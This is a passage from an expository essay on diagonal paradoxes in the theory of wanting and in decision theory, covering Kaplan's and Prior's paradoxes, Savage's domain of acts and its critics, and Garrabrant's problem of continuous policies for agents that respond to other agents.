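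Whittle (2009), in *Epistemically Possible Worlds and Propositions*, accepts that consequence. Some sentences seem to express something but don't. Suppose Nixon says that everything Dean says about Watergate is true, Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is untrue, and neither says anything else about it. The logician Saul Kripke used this example to show how ordinary sentences can fail to be true or false, and Whittle thinks the sentence for Λ can fail in the same way. Prior had suggested something similar, but Bacon and colleagues point out that W can also mean "it seems to the agent that it wants". Prior would then have to deny that the monk even seems to want that nothing he seems to want be true.

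### Possibilities that nobody can rule out

Whittle also argues that Lewis's reply fails for another kind of world. In the eighteenth century, for all anyone knew, water was not H2O. On the usual view, water couldn't have been anything else, so Lewis's possible worlds don't include the possibility that those people couldn't rule out. Some philosophers therefore use epistemically possible worlds, which are ways things might be as far as anyone could tell before knowing anything about the world. Sets of these worlds are attractive as objects of wanting, since a person can want a glass of water without having any view about H2O.

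On a natural account, there is such a world for every complete and consistent description that nobody could rule out a priori (by reasoning alone). Whittle's argument is about asking, but it would work equally well for wanting. For each proposition P, consider the hypothesis that P is the only proposition anyone asks about and that nobody establishes anything a priori. Either someone could rule out this hypothesis a priori or nobody could.

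If it can't, there is an epistemically possible world where the hypothesis is true. If it can, someone could carry out the reasoning, so there is a world where somebody establishes a priori that the hypothesis is false, and establishes nothing else. Either way P gets a world of its own, and Cantor's theorem makes that impossible. Lewis could deny that P is ever the only thing anyone thinks about, and nothing more followed. Here the denial itself supplies another world for P. (Whittle's full argument attaches a person and a time to each world, to keep different acts of reasoning apart.)

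The most doubtful step is the assumption that somebody could establish just that one truth. If anyone who works out that one hypothesis is false must also work out that many others are false, one world might serve for many propositions, in which case the argument would fail. Whittle does not defend the assumption in detail. But unless the argument can be blocked in some such way, a theory of epistemically possible worlds has to exclude some descriptions that nobody could ever rule out, even though it was supposed to include exactly those.

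### Orders of propositions

Kaplan's own remedy was to arrange propositions in orders, following Russell's hierarchy. A claim about all propositions covers only those up to a given order, and the claim itself belongs to a higher one. "Nothing of order 0 that the agent wants is true" is a proposition of order 1. The monk can want this and nothing else, and he gets what he wants because he wants nothing of order 0.

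This neatly solves the monk's problem, but it makes many ordinary generalizations impossible. Whittle's example is "knowledge implies truth", which philosophers mean to apply to all propositions, whatever their order. Even the theory's own claim that every proposition has an order seems to break its rules. The theory must also give up universal instantiation. Suppose there were two quantifiers, "everything₀" and "everything₁", and both obeyed that rule. If everything₀ is F, then any given proposition is F, so everything₁ is F, and the same reasoning works in reverse. The two quantifiers would then be equivalent, and the orders would make no difference.

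A less drastic option leaves the quantifiers unchanged and divides wanting into several relations. The monk wants₂ that nothing he wants₁ be true, and we overlook the difference because English has one verb for both. Bacon and colleagues observe that this handles Prior's theorem better than Kaplan's paradox. There are still more sets of worlds than worlds, so most of those sets can't be the only thing an agent wants₁.

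Lindström keeps possible worlds and lets the range of "all propositions" depend on the context of use. The same sentence can then express different propositions in different worlds. Lindström proves that if a range of propositions satisfies plenitude, the version of Λ that quantifies over that range lies outside it. The proof has the same structure as Russell's argument that every set leaves out some set. It is some reason to think that "proposition" is indefinitely extensible, a view that faces the same difficulties as relativism about "everything".

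### Wanting when there is nothing one wants

Bacon and colleagues also examine keeping the monk's story by restricting universal instantiation without introducing orders. Someone can say that Pegasus flies although there is no such thing as Pegasus. It doesn't follow that there is something that they said flies. Similarly, the monk might want that nothing he wants be true although there is nothing that he wants. Step 2 of Prior's proof then fails, because "everything the agent wants is false" no longer applies to Λ.

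A model with three worlds shows that this is consistent. Its quantifiers range over just two propositions, one true in all three worlds and one true in none. The agent wants the first in world 1 and the second in world 2. In world 3 it wants only the proposition true in exactly worlds 2 and 3, which is outside the range of the quantifiers. Λ is false in world 1, where the agent wants a truth, and true in world 2, where it wants a falsehood. Λ is also true in world 3, where the agent wants nothing in the range. So Λ is true in exactly worlds 2 and 3, which makes it the only proposition the agent wants in world 3.

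To avoid the contradiction, the model's quantifiers have to leave out propositions such as "The agent wants the necessary truth", which is true only in world 1. Bacon and colleagues prove more generally that the contradiction returns if the quantifiers range over at least one proposition and combining propositions in the range with "not", "and", "the agent wants that" and "every" always gives another proposition in the range.

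A further problem arises if the physical facts fix all the others, including facts about what people want. Then some physical proposition, which Bacon and colleagues call Fire, is presumably true in exactly the worlds where Λ is. Suppose an agent wants only Fire. If Fire is true, so is Λ, so nothing the agent wants is true, which contradicts Fire being true. If Fire is false, nothing the agent wants is true, so Λ is true, and so is Fire, which is again a contradiction. Plenitude therefore fails for Fire, as it did for tails in the coin example, even though Fire isn't about wanting. To avoid this result, one has to deny that Fire exists in every world, or that combinations of physical propositions are always propositions.

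Bacon and colleagues also prove that, even with instantiation restricted, the agent can't want something while everything it wants has the same truth value as Λ. If the agent wants any truth, Λ is false, so that truth doesn't match Λ. If it wants only falsehoods, Λ is true, so none of them match. The proof doesn't assume that the quantifiers range over Λ, so excluding Λ from their range makes no difference. Restricting instantiation therefore doesn't save the intuition that this combination of wants is possible. If we have to give up some such intuitions anyway, we have less reason to weaken logic to save the one about the monk.

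Williamson also raises a problem for the rest of science. If general claims about propositions don't automatically apply to their instances, a physicist who uses such a claim must each time add the premise that the relevant proposition exists. It would be strange for an explanation in physics to depend on assumptions about the limits of wanting. Williamson would rather divide up the attitude verbs, which physics doesn't use.

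### Accepting the result

The alternative is to accept that plenitude is false, as Bueno and colleagues readily do. They work in object theory, a formal theory of abstract objects, and argue that Kaplan's central premise is logically false both there and in the modal logic Kaplan used. They conclude that the premise can't generate a paradox.

The proof that plenitude is false is hard to dispute once one grants universal instantiation, but it doesn't explain why the monk's case is so easy to imagine. Bacon and colleagues are inclined to accept Prior's theorem, but find it unsatisfactory to suppose that logic would somehow stop a person from speaking or make them say something extra. They suspect that there are several relations of thinking where we see only one. Williamson suggests that what someone has an attitude towards, if anything, depends on many factors that are not obvious even to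 that person, so the monk could be wrong about what he wants, or about wanting anything. Neither suggestion is yet a worked-out explanation.

Drawing finer distinctions between propositions can make the problem worse. Wanting to see Hesperus differs from wanting to see Phosphorus, although both are names for Venus and they are the same thing in every possible world. One way to mark the difference is to add impossible worlds, where Hesperus and Phosphorus are two things, and to treat propositions as sets of possible and impossible worlds. The philosopher Takashi Yagisawa noticed that this brings back Kaplan's paradox in a form that Lewis's reply doesn't answer. For each proposition, it is either possible or impossible that the agent wants only that proposition. If it is possible, it happens in a possible world, and if it is impossible, it happens in an impossible one. So every proposition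 gets its own world, but there are more propositions than worlds.

Impossible worlds don't have to obey logic, so perhaps an agent could want only p and also want only q in the same one. But suppose that in every world where the agent impossibly wants only p, it also doesn't want only p. Then "the agent wants only p" and "the agent wants only p and doesn't want only p" are true in the same worlds and count as one proposition, even though impossible worlds were supposed to distinguish such propositions.

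A more promising approach identifies a proposition with the set of its truthmakers instead of a set of worlds. Truthmakers are the parts of reality that would make the proposition true, and they can be much smaller than a world. Possible worlds are the largest consistent truthmakers, and the approach uses them only to explain possibility and necessity. Saying that the agent couldn't want only p then means that it doesn't want only p in any possible world, and no impossible world where it does is needed. This removes Yagisawa's version of the paradox, but Prior's theorem still holds because its proof doesn't depend on what propositions are made of.

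### Wanting one's life to go badly

A related paradox concerns the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, according to which a person's life goes well for them to the extent that their desires come true. Critics object that some desires are bad for us, such as the desire to be badly off. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the version that counts people's actual desires, arguing that each supposedly defective desire is either not defective or defective in a way the theory allows.

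Ben Bradley objects that the desire to be badly off can make the theory contradict itself. *A Paradox for Some Theories of Welfare* (2008), a blog post that takes its title from Bradley's paper, gives the example. Epimenides has a desire of strength 5 for an apple and a desire of strength 10 that his life go badly. He doesn't get the apple. Each desire adds its strength to his welfare if it comes true and subtracts it if it doesn't. If the second desire comes true, his total is −5 + 10 = 5, so his life goes well, which means the desire hasn't come true. If it doesn't come true, his total is −5 − 10 = −15, so his life goes badly, which means the desire has come true.

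Whether the contradiction arises depends on x, the total from all his other desires. Say that a life goes badly when its total is below zero. If x is less than −10, his life goes badly even with the extra 10 points, so his desire is satisfied. If x is 10 or more, his life doesn't go badly even without them, so his desire is not satisfied. The contradiction arises only when x is at least −10 but less than 10, because then the desire to be badly off is strong enough to determine whether his life goes badly. If he has no other desires, x is 0, and his case is very close to the monk's.

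Bradley's argument applies to any theory on which welfare depends on both a person's attitudes to propositions and whether those propositions are true. Such theories include desire-satisfaction theories and the view that pleasure is worth more when what one is pleased about is true. The argument does not apply to a theory that counts only how pleasant a life feels, since Epimenides can enjoy the thought that his life is going badly whether or not it is. Nor does it apply to a theory that lists goods such as health, regardless of whether anyone's attitudes match the facts.

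Defenders of the desire theory could refuse to count desires about one's own welfare. This avoids the contradiction but looks arbitrary, since many people want their lives to go well and seem to benefit when they do. Defenders could instead let desires be satisfied by degrees. Suppose Epimenides' life goes badly to degree 1 at a total of −15 and to degree 0 at a total of 5, changing steadily in between. If his desire is half satisfied, it leaves his total unchanged at −5. At that total his life goes half badly, so his desire is half satisfied, as required. In terms of the general diagonal argument, swapping true and false has no fixed point, but reversing a continuous scale has one in the middle. The contradiction returns if he wants his total to be below zero, because that is either true or false.

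### Orderings that nobody holds

The paradox of desire is a problem for theories that calculate welfare from desires, not for preference orderings themselves. Kaplan's and Prior's results do apply to preferences, but only by limiting who can hold which ones. In the coin example, the ordering that ranks the tails worlds above the heads worlds is complete and transitive, but the agent never holds it, given the wants in the table. With different wants the agent could hold it, but there would then be some other ordering that it never holds.

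Prior's theorem excludes a more specific case, in which an agent's only want is that nothing it wants be true. But a second agent can want only that nothing the first agent wants be true, and this gives a valid ordering of the worlds. The first agent can also compare Λ with other propositions. For example, in the world with rain and tails, it prefers heads to tails, and tails is true in exactly the worlds where Λ is.

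If the worlds form a set and propositions are sets of worlds, the propositions form a set too, and one ordering can rank them all. With Kaplan's orders, any ranking would cover propositions only up to some order, so an agent could have a ranking for each order but no ranking of every proposition.

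## Ranking every conceivable act

A ranking of propositions describes what an agent wants. To decide what to do, the agent also has to rank its possible actions, usually without knowing what they will lead to. Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of how to do this in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, a cook finishing an omelette has five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten.

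| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, the cells contain outcomes, and each row is an act. The cook can choose from only three acts, but two states and six outcomes allow 36 possible rows. In Savage's theory, the cook ranks them all. One of the 33 acts the cook can't choose produces a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is rotten.

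Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of all acts is complete and transitive and satisfies his other axioms, we can assign a probability to every event (a set of states) and a utility to every outcome so that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The preferences determine the probabilities uniquely, and they determine the utilities once we choose a zero and a unit. Savage needed so many acts because he derived probabilities from preferences alone, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in their lotteries as given.

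### What the extra acts are for

If an agent prefers $100 to nothing, we can find out whether it thinks rain is more likely than tails by asking it to choose between $100 if it rains and $100 if a coin lands tails. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that acts with two outcomes reveal how the agent compares events, while constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, reveal how it compares outcomes.

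According to *Great Expectations. Part I*, Savage's first five axioms guarantee a consistent ranking of events by likelihood if the domain contains every simple act (one with finitely many outcomes). Savage added another axiom to turn the ranking into numbers. Roughly, the axiom requires that we can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act on any one of them never reverses a strict preference. This requires infinitely many states, so the small examples here illustrate the domain but don't satisfy all the axioms.

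Savage also needed to combine parts of different acts. Under his sure-thing principle, if two acts give the same outcomes on some event, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what those outcomes are. To apply the principle, we have to change an act's outcomes on that event and keep the rest, and the resulting act must still be in the domain.

Once the probabilities are available, Savage measured utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, by finding a bet exactly as good as getting a given outcome for certain. This requires a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome whatever the state of the world. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage assumed this tacitly and never listed it among his axioms. In the omelette example, one constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelette even when the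 sixth egg is rotten, which no real act could do.

### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage didn't intend people to apply his theory to everything at once. He distinguished small worlds, which describe only what matters for the decision at hand, from the grand world, whose states specify everything the agent might care about. In the grand world, the agent makes only one decision. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) say in *Rationality of Belief* that Savage partly caricatured his own view by describing an act as a strategy adopted once and for all before birth.

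In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside a small world. Binmore thinks Savage said this because he expected people's snap judgements to conflict. People would then have to revise those judgements until they satisfied the axioms, which is feasible only if they can think through every contingency in advance.

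Many economists later dropped the restriction to small worlds and put anything an agent might be uncertain about into the description of a state. Gilboa and colleagues object that nothing could then guide the agent's initial probabilities, because the states already include any evidence and the agent needs probabilities from before it had that evidence. An agent with preferences over everything has the same problem, because it can't use a small world that leaves most things out.

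### States built from actions

The economist Kenneth Arrow defined a state as a description of the world complete enough to determine the outcome of every action. Schipper (2016) applies this definition literally in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*. A state becomes a function that assigns an outcome to every available action, and the canonical state space is the set of all such functions. If the actions are owning a firm and not owning it, and each can lead to $100 or $0, there are four states.

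| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An act in Savage's sense assigns $100 or $0 to each of the four states, so there are 16 acts. Schipper calls an act coherent if, in every state, it gives an outcome that some available action gives there. A coherent act must give $100 in s1 and $0 in s4, so only four acts are coherent.

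| Coherent act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Whichever pays more | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Whichever pays less | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Schipper suggests thinking of acts like the last two as contracts that make someone the owner in some states and not in others. The remaining twelve acts pay $100 in a state where no action pays $100, or $0 in a state where every action pays $100, or both. They include "always $100" and "always $0". Every constant act on a canonical state space with two or more outcomes is incoherent, because for any outcome there is a state in which every action leads to a different one.

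With two outcomes, exactly a quarter of the acts are coherent however many actions there are, because a coherent act's outcome is fixed in only two states. The proportion can be much smaller with more outcomes. For example, two actions and three outcomes give nine states and 19,683 acts, of which 64 are coherent.

### Turning acts into actions

Suppose a bank now offers all 16 acts as contracts. A state then has to settle what each of these available actions leads to, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, states. The number of acts is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

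Repeating the process never produces a set of actions that includes every act. For any set of actions with at least two possible outcomes, say $100 and $0, there is a state in which every action leads to $0. An act that pays $100 in that state differs from every action in the set, so the set doesn't include it.

Cantor's theorem shows that no one-to-one pairing of acts with actions can cover every act. States are functions from actions to outcomes, so there are more states than actions. Acts are functions from states to outcomes, so there are more acts than states. Even if we went through infinitely many rounds and pooled all the actions, they would still form a set, and the same argument would apply to it. The process stops only if there is a single possible outcome, which gives one state and one act.

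An agent can still rank all the acts at a given stage. If it has a probability for each of the 65,536 states and prefers $100 to nothing, it can rank all 2^65,536 acts by expected utility. The argument does rule out a domain that contains every act on its own states, when those states allow every combination of outcomes for the acts in the domain.

Going from four states to 65,536 makes sense if the bank might break any of its contracts. If the agent is certain that the bank will honor every contract, only four of those states remain possible, one for each of the original states. The 16 contracts are then all the acts on those four states, so the number of states stops growing.

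Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, removes states from the omelette example in a similar way. Breaking the egg into the bowl could show it to be good or rotten, and so could breaking it into the saucer, which makes four states. A cook who thinks that neither test can fail rules out the two states where the results conflict, leaving Savage's good and rotten. This is a natural simplification for an egg, but an agent with preferences over everything would need the same certainty about every contract anyone could write.

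### Sunshine if it rains

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987), the economist Robert Aumann objected that Savage's domain is so large that it includes nonsense, such as an act that brings sunshine if it rains and rain if it doesn't. In a reply quoted by Schipper, Savage said he found such an act "fanciful" but not nonsense, and would live with acts of this kind until something better came along.

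Aumann also described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. He can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin toss. He thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he prefers to bet on her survival because the money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's method, this preference would mean that he thinks she will probably live. If $100 is worth a quarter as much to him when she dies, his bets would imply an 80% chance of survival, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

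Savage admitted that this was a serious difficulty. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he said that his book's discussion of small worlds already reflected an awareness of it. He responded to the example itself by saying he could imagine that the wife "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". Karni finds it far-fetched that anyone making a decision thinks this way, and puts the wife's survival among the outcomes instead of the states. The constant act "she lives" then becomes an imaginary treatment that always works, which is at least conceivable. But separating the man's beliefs from his feelings about money would require him to bet on how the operation goes while his wife receives the imaginary treatment instead. Karni acknowledges that if she can't have both the operation and the treatment, nobody could settle the bet.

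### Which acts an agent can compare

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) conclude that completeness matters less than economists often assume. They write that the conceivable acts outnumber the available ones by "two orders of magnitude", meaning that the set of all functions is taken twice, not that there are a hundred times as many acts. The agent can't compare most pairs of conceivable acts, so a theory loses little by letting the agent leave them unranked.

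In the firm example, 16 acts make 120 pairs. Gilboa has argued elsewhere that we could observe a choice within only one pair, owning the firm and not owning it. Schipper replies that contracts make all four coherent acts available, which gives six pairs. Even on Schipper's count, nobody could offer the agent a real choice within any of the other 114 pairs.

This is a good argument about evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks the preferences. An agent that already has probabilities for the four states can easily rank all 16 acts. But Savage wanted to derive the probabilities from the ranking, so for his purpose the agent can't use those probabilities to rank the acts.

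*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the full domain on the grounds that we can add hypothetical acts without changing the agent's preferences among the original ones. We can, but the original preferences don't determine the new ones. If the agent prefers owning the firm to not owning it, we can infer only that the agent thinks s2 is more likely than s3. We could extend the preference to a ranking on which s1 is almost certain, or to one on which s4 is. So the derived probabilities depend largely on how the agent compares acts that nobody could offer it.

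### Fewer states or fewer acts

Schipper considers one repair, which is to keep only the states in which every outcome results from some action. In the firm example these are s2 and s3. All four resulting acts are coherent, including "always $100", which is a contract to own the firm in s2 but not in s3. But the agent can no longer express a belief that both actions will pay, or that neither will. The model assigns those possibilities probability zero, although nothing in the agent's choices shows that the agent does.

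This can make a reasonable agent look irrational. In an example due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on green, but would rather win on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". If the only states are red, green and blue, no probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than green and the second implies the reverse. Schipper supposes instead that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour plus one brown ball, which pays out for bets on red and on "green or blue". Red is then worth about $34 and green $33, while "green or blue" is worth $67 and "red or blue" $66, so the popular choices maximize expected value. A tiny doubt about the rules of the experiment would be enough to give the same result.

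Another option is to keep all the states and rank only coherent acts. This loses information about the same two states, s1 and s4, because all coherent acts have the same outcome in s1, and all have the same outcome in s4. To find out whether the agent thinks s1 is more likely than s2, we would check whether it prefers $100 only in s1 to $100 only in s2. But the second act is incoherent, because it pays nothing in s1. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) makes the general point that Savage's strategy of proof isn't feasible if some simple acts are missing.

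An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need the missing probabilities to choose between coherent acts, but a more cautious agent might. Suppose it has two candidate sets of probabilities for three states, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and judges each act by the lower of its two expected values. In Schipper's example, act a pays $132, $0 and −$36 in the three states, and act b pays $36, $60 and −$36. The lower values are $24 for a and $20 for b, so the agent chooses a. If we drop the third state, where both acts pay the same, and keep the relative probabilities of the other two, the lower values become $44 for a and $48 for b, so the agent chooses b.

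Side bets can recover some of the missing probabilities. Karni notes that people can bet money on a horse race without imagining a race that one horse can't lose. Bets could likewise reveal how likely the agent thinks owning the firm is to pay, and how likely not owning it is to pay. They can't reveal the probability of s2, because the agent takes only one of the actions and never sees what the other would have led to. If each action has a one-half chance of paying, s2 could have any probability from zero to one half. That probability doesn't affect whether the agent should own the firm, but depending on it, the contract for whichever pays more could be worth anything from $50 to $100.

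### Keeping the incoherent acts

We could also follow Savage and tolerate incoherent acts. Schipper observes that people do sign contracts that contradict themselves, which is one reason some of these contracts end up in court. Savage's proof then still yields all the probabilities. But those probabilities depend on what people say about acts that nobody can perform, and Schipper doubts that we could always design an experiment to test the answers. Savage was content to ask people what they would do in imagined situations, especially to check whether their decisions were consistent.

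That defence works better for unusual situations than for impossible ones. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects to requiring an agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as flipping a coin to control whether there is a nuclear attack. It favours Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which agents rank propositions instead.

### Two constant acts instead of many

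Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, provided the agent prefers one to the other. Suppose the two are winning $100 and keeping the status quo. We can combine them into acts that yield $100 if a given event occurs and the status quo otherwise. From the agent's preferences among these combined acts, we can derive probabilities just as Savage did, because that part of his proof used no other constant acts.

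Utilities need a new method of measurement, one that doesn't require the agent to imagine making a six-egg omelette with a rotten egg. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8, and consider the act that gives the omelette if the egg is good and the status quo if it is rotten. Set the utility of the status quo at 0 and of $100 at 1. If the agent finds this act as good as one that gives $100 with probability 0.6 and the status quo otherwise, the omelette has utility 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

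In this version, the utility of an outcome can depend on the states in which it occurs. The theory covers acts with finitely many outcomes and some with an infinite sequence of outcomes, but not Savage's more general infinite acts. Gaifman and Liu argue that this is enough for the decisions people actually face. Their later paper, *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018), also drops Savage's assumption that any countably infinite combination of events is itself an event.

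These changes preserve all the probabilities, but each of the two remaining constant acts must still be worth the same in every state, and Aumann's example shows that even $100 may be worth more in some states than in others. The two acts are also incoherent on a canonical state space, unless their prizes are separate from the outcomes of the actions, as in Karni's bets. The theory is still a considerable improvement on Savage's, which needs a constant act for every outcome.

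### Continuous acts

Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, rank only continuous acts, for a physical reason. A drug's effect varies continuously with a patient's blood chemistry, so no drug works well just below some cholesterol level and fails completely just above it. The theory allows further restrictions on which continuous acts are feasible, but all constant acts have to stay, so these restrictions don't solve the problem of the impossible omelette.

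Splicing two continuous acts usually creates a jump where they meet, so Savage's way of deriving preferences conditional on an event doesn't work here. Pivato and Vergopoulos instead start with a separate ranking for each event the agent can observe. They also require the domain to be rich enough that, for any act on one event and any act on a neighbouring event, the first can be continued onto the neighbouring event in a way that is exactly as good as the second. Differentiable acts can meet this condition, but polynomials can't, because a polynomial's values on any small interval determine it everywhere.

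Given their axioms, the rankings determine a unique probability for every observable event, but none for other events. Suppose a doctor measures two kinds of cholesterol separately and finds one between 7.45 and 8.55 and the other between 10.2 and 11.8. The right prescription depends on whether the total is below 20. The measurements place it between 17.65 and 20.35, and if the doctor has no instrument for measuring the total, "below 20" may have no probability. Savage's theory would give it one, but only by requiring the doctor to rank treatments whose effects change abruptly at 20.

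Requiring acts to be continuous also affects the counting argument. If the states are the points of an ordinary space and the outcomes are real numbers, there are more functions from states to outcomes than there are states, but exactly as many continuous acts as states. The number of states would grow again if each continuous act became a new action and every assignment of outcomes to those actions counted as a state.

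## Agents whose choices depend on other agents

In Savage's omelette example, whether the egg is rotten doesn't depend on what the cook is like. But how another agent behaves may depend on whom it is dealing with. A policy for dealing with other agents assigns a response to every agent one could meet, including agents with that same policy. If every such policy belongs to some agent, the agents label both the rows and the columns of a table of responses, and the diagonal argument seems to apply directly.

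Scott Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) poses a version of this problem that the diagonal argument doesn't settle. An agent observes one other agent and then takes one of two actions. It may randomize, so its response is the probability of taking the first action, a number in [0,1]. Let X be the space of all agents, meaning the collection of agents together with a notion of which ones are close to one another. A policy is a continuous function from X to [0,1], so a small change in the observed agent makes only a small change in the response. The problem is to find a space X and a continuous map f that assigns a policy to each agent and leaves no policy out.

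The map f has to be continuous because an agent's policy shouldn't change abruptly when the agent changes slightly. Continuity also means that if a third agent responds continuously to policies, it responds continuously to the agents with those policies. Garrabrant also had a mathematical motive. Brouwer's theorem, like Lawvere's, guarantees fixed points, and it does so for every continuous function from a ball, a square or an interval to itself. The two theorems have quite different proofs, but a suitable X would make the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem a consequence of Lawvere's.

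One commenter on the post pointed out that continuity rules out perfect play in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The matching player should always show heads if the opponent's probability of showing heads is above one half, and always show tails if it is below, so the best response jumps at one half. But a player who moves smoothly from all tails to all heads as that probability rises from 0.499 to 0.501 never gives up more than a tenth of a cent per dollar staked.

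### Two responses and a continuum of responses

If agents could only cooperate or defect, without randomizing, no space X would work. One policy would be to cooperate with exactly those agents that defect against themselves. An agent with this policy would cooperate with itself if and only if it defected against itself, which is impossible.

With responses in [0,1], the corresponding policy is to cooperate with probability 1 − p, where p is the probability that the other agent cooperates with itself. When an agent with this policy meets itself, it cooperates with probability one half, the solution to p = 1 − p. No other continuous rule t(p) produces a contradiction either. The graph of t starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where t(p) = p. The rule "cooperate if p is below one half and otherwise defect" has no such point, but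 it isn't continuous. A counting argument doesn't settle the matter either, since continuous policies, like continuous acts, need not outnumber the points of the space.

Whether X exists can depend on the shape of the set of responses. Suppose each agent responds by pointing in a compass direction, and one agent always points 90 degrees clockwise of wherever the other agent would point when meeting a copy of itself. When this agent meets its own copy, it would have to point 90 degrees clockwise of its own direction, which is impossible. So no X exists for responses on a circle. Garrabrant uses this as a quick test, since any construction for [0,1] that would work equally well for a circle must contain a mistake.

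Garrabrant originally asked for a stronger condition, a one-to-one match between agents and policies that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed that this is impossible. Given such a match, Lawvere's proof would give a fixed point for each continuous function t from [0,1] to itself, and the fixed point would vary continuously with t. But suppose t adds s to every number, stopping at 0 and 1. Its only fixed point is 1 when s is slightly above zero and 0 when s is slightly below, so the fixed point jumps as s passes through zero. This argument doesn't rule out a map that is only required to reach every policy, because there may be no continuous way to pick an agent for each policy.

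### A fair agent

Garrabrant later posed a stronger version of the problem, which he motivated with the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and let a(b) be the probability that agent a cooperates with agent b.

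A suitable X would already contain some useful agents. For any fixed agent a, the function that sends each agent b to b(a) is continuous, so it is some agent's policy. That agent treats everyone the way they treat a. A better agent would treat everyone the way they treat *it*, which Garrabrant calls a FairBot. The original problem doesn't guarantee that one exists, because the agent that copies how others treat a may not be a itself.

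The stronger version requires the map f to be *ubiquitous*. This means that for every continuous recipe that assigns each agent a policy, which need not be the one it has, at least one agent already has the policy assigned to it. A ubiquitous map leaves no policy out, because a recipe can assign the same policy to every agent. If a recipe assigns each agent a the policy of treating every agent b as b treats a, then an agent that already has its assigned policy is a FairBot.

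One might expect a contradiction when a FairBot meets an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability 1 − p with anyone who cooperates with it with probability p. If FairBot cooperates with probability q, so does UnfairBot, but UnfairBot also cooperates with probability 1 − q. Both therefore cooperate half the time. (Reflective oracles, a different framework for programs that reason about one another, also contain a FairBot.)

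### Policies that change too sharply

The known obstacles to Garrabrant's problem come from how sharply policies can vary. As a finite example, suppose we describe agents by strings of bits, and consider policies that cooperate or defect depending only on the first ten bits of the other agent's description. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit strings, so there are 2^1,024 such policies. To determine which one an agent has, we need at least 1,024 bits of its own description. In general, if policies depend on the first n bits of the other agent's description, we need at least 2^n bits of an agent's own description to determine its policy.

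David Simmons used a similar idea in the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*. Suppose we can measure distances between agents, and require responses to be uniformly continuous, meaning that any desired accuracy in the response is guaranteed by some accuracy in observing the agents, which is the same everywhere in the space. Simmons proved that no space has an agent for every uniformly continuous policy if the whole table of responses is uniformly continuous too. He chose pairs of agents so close together that, for every policy in the table, the responses to the nth pair differ by at most 1/2^n. He then constructed a policy whose responses to the nth pair differ by slightly more than that. This policy is still uniformly continuous, because the differences shrink to zero, but no agent has it.

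Stuart Armstrong proved that, for ordinary continuity, X can't be a manifold (such as a line, a sphere or a higher-dimensional version of them) or a union of countably many manifolds inside a space with distances. This rules out even the rational numbers, because there are countably many of them and a single point is a manifold. The proof requires X to be a union of countably many compact pieces and its notion of closeness to depend only on which sequences converge. The only consequence of compactness we need here is that, for any margin of error, finitely many policies in a compact collection approximate all the others to within that margin.

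1. If no agent is a limit of other agents, every function on X is continuous, and Cantor's theorem rules X out.
2. Otherwise, some sequence of distinct agents y₁, y₂, … converges to an agent y. The responses of any policy to these agents converge to its response to y. Conversely, any convergent sequence of responses extends to a policy on the whole of X.
3. Number the compact pieces of X. Since f is continuous, the agents in piece i have a compact collection of policies. Finitely many of these approximate the rest, so they all settle down at a common rate. Beyond some point in the sequence, each policy's responses stay within 1/2^(i+1) of its response to y.
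4. For each i, choose an agent beyond that point, further along the sequence each time. Let a new policy respond to this agent with 1/2^i, and to y and all the other agents in the sequence with 0. These responses converge to 0, so they extend to a policy on X.
5. No agent in piece i has the new policy, because it strays too far from its limit too late in the sequence. Every agent is in some piece, so no agent has it.

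Armstrong gets the last two steps from a general theorem about complete spaces, while the version here constructs the missing policy directly. The construction is a kind of diagonal argument, but it handles whole pieces of the space at once and doesn't depend on how agents respond to themselves.

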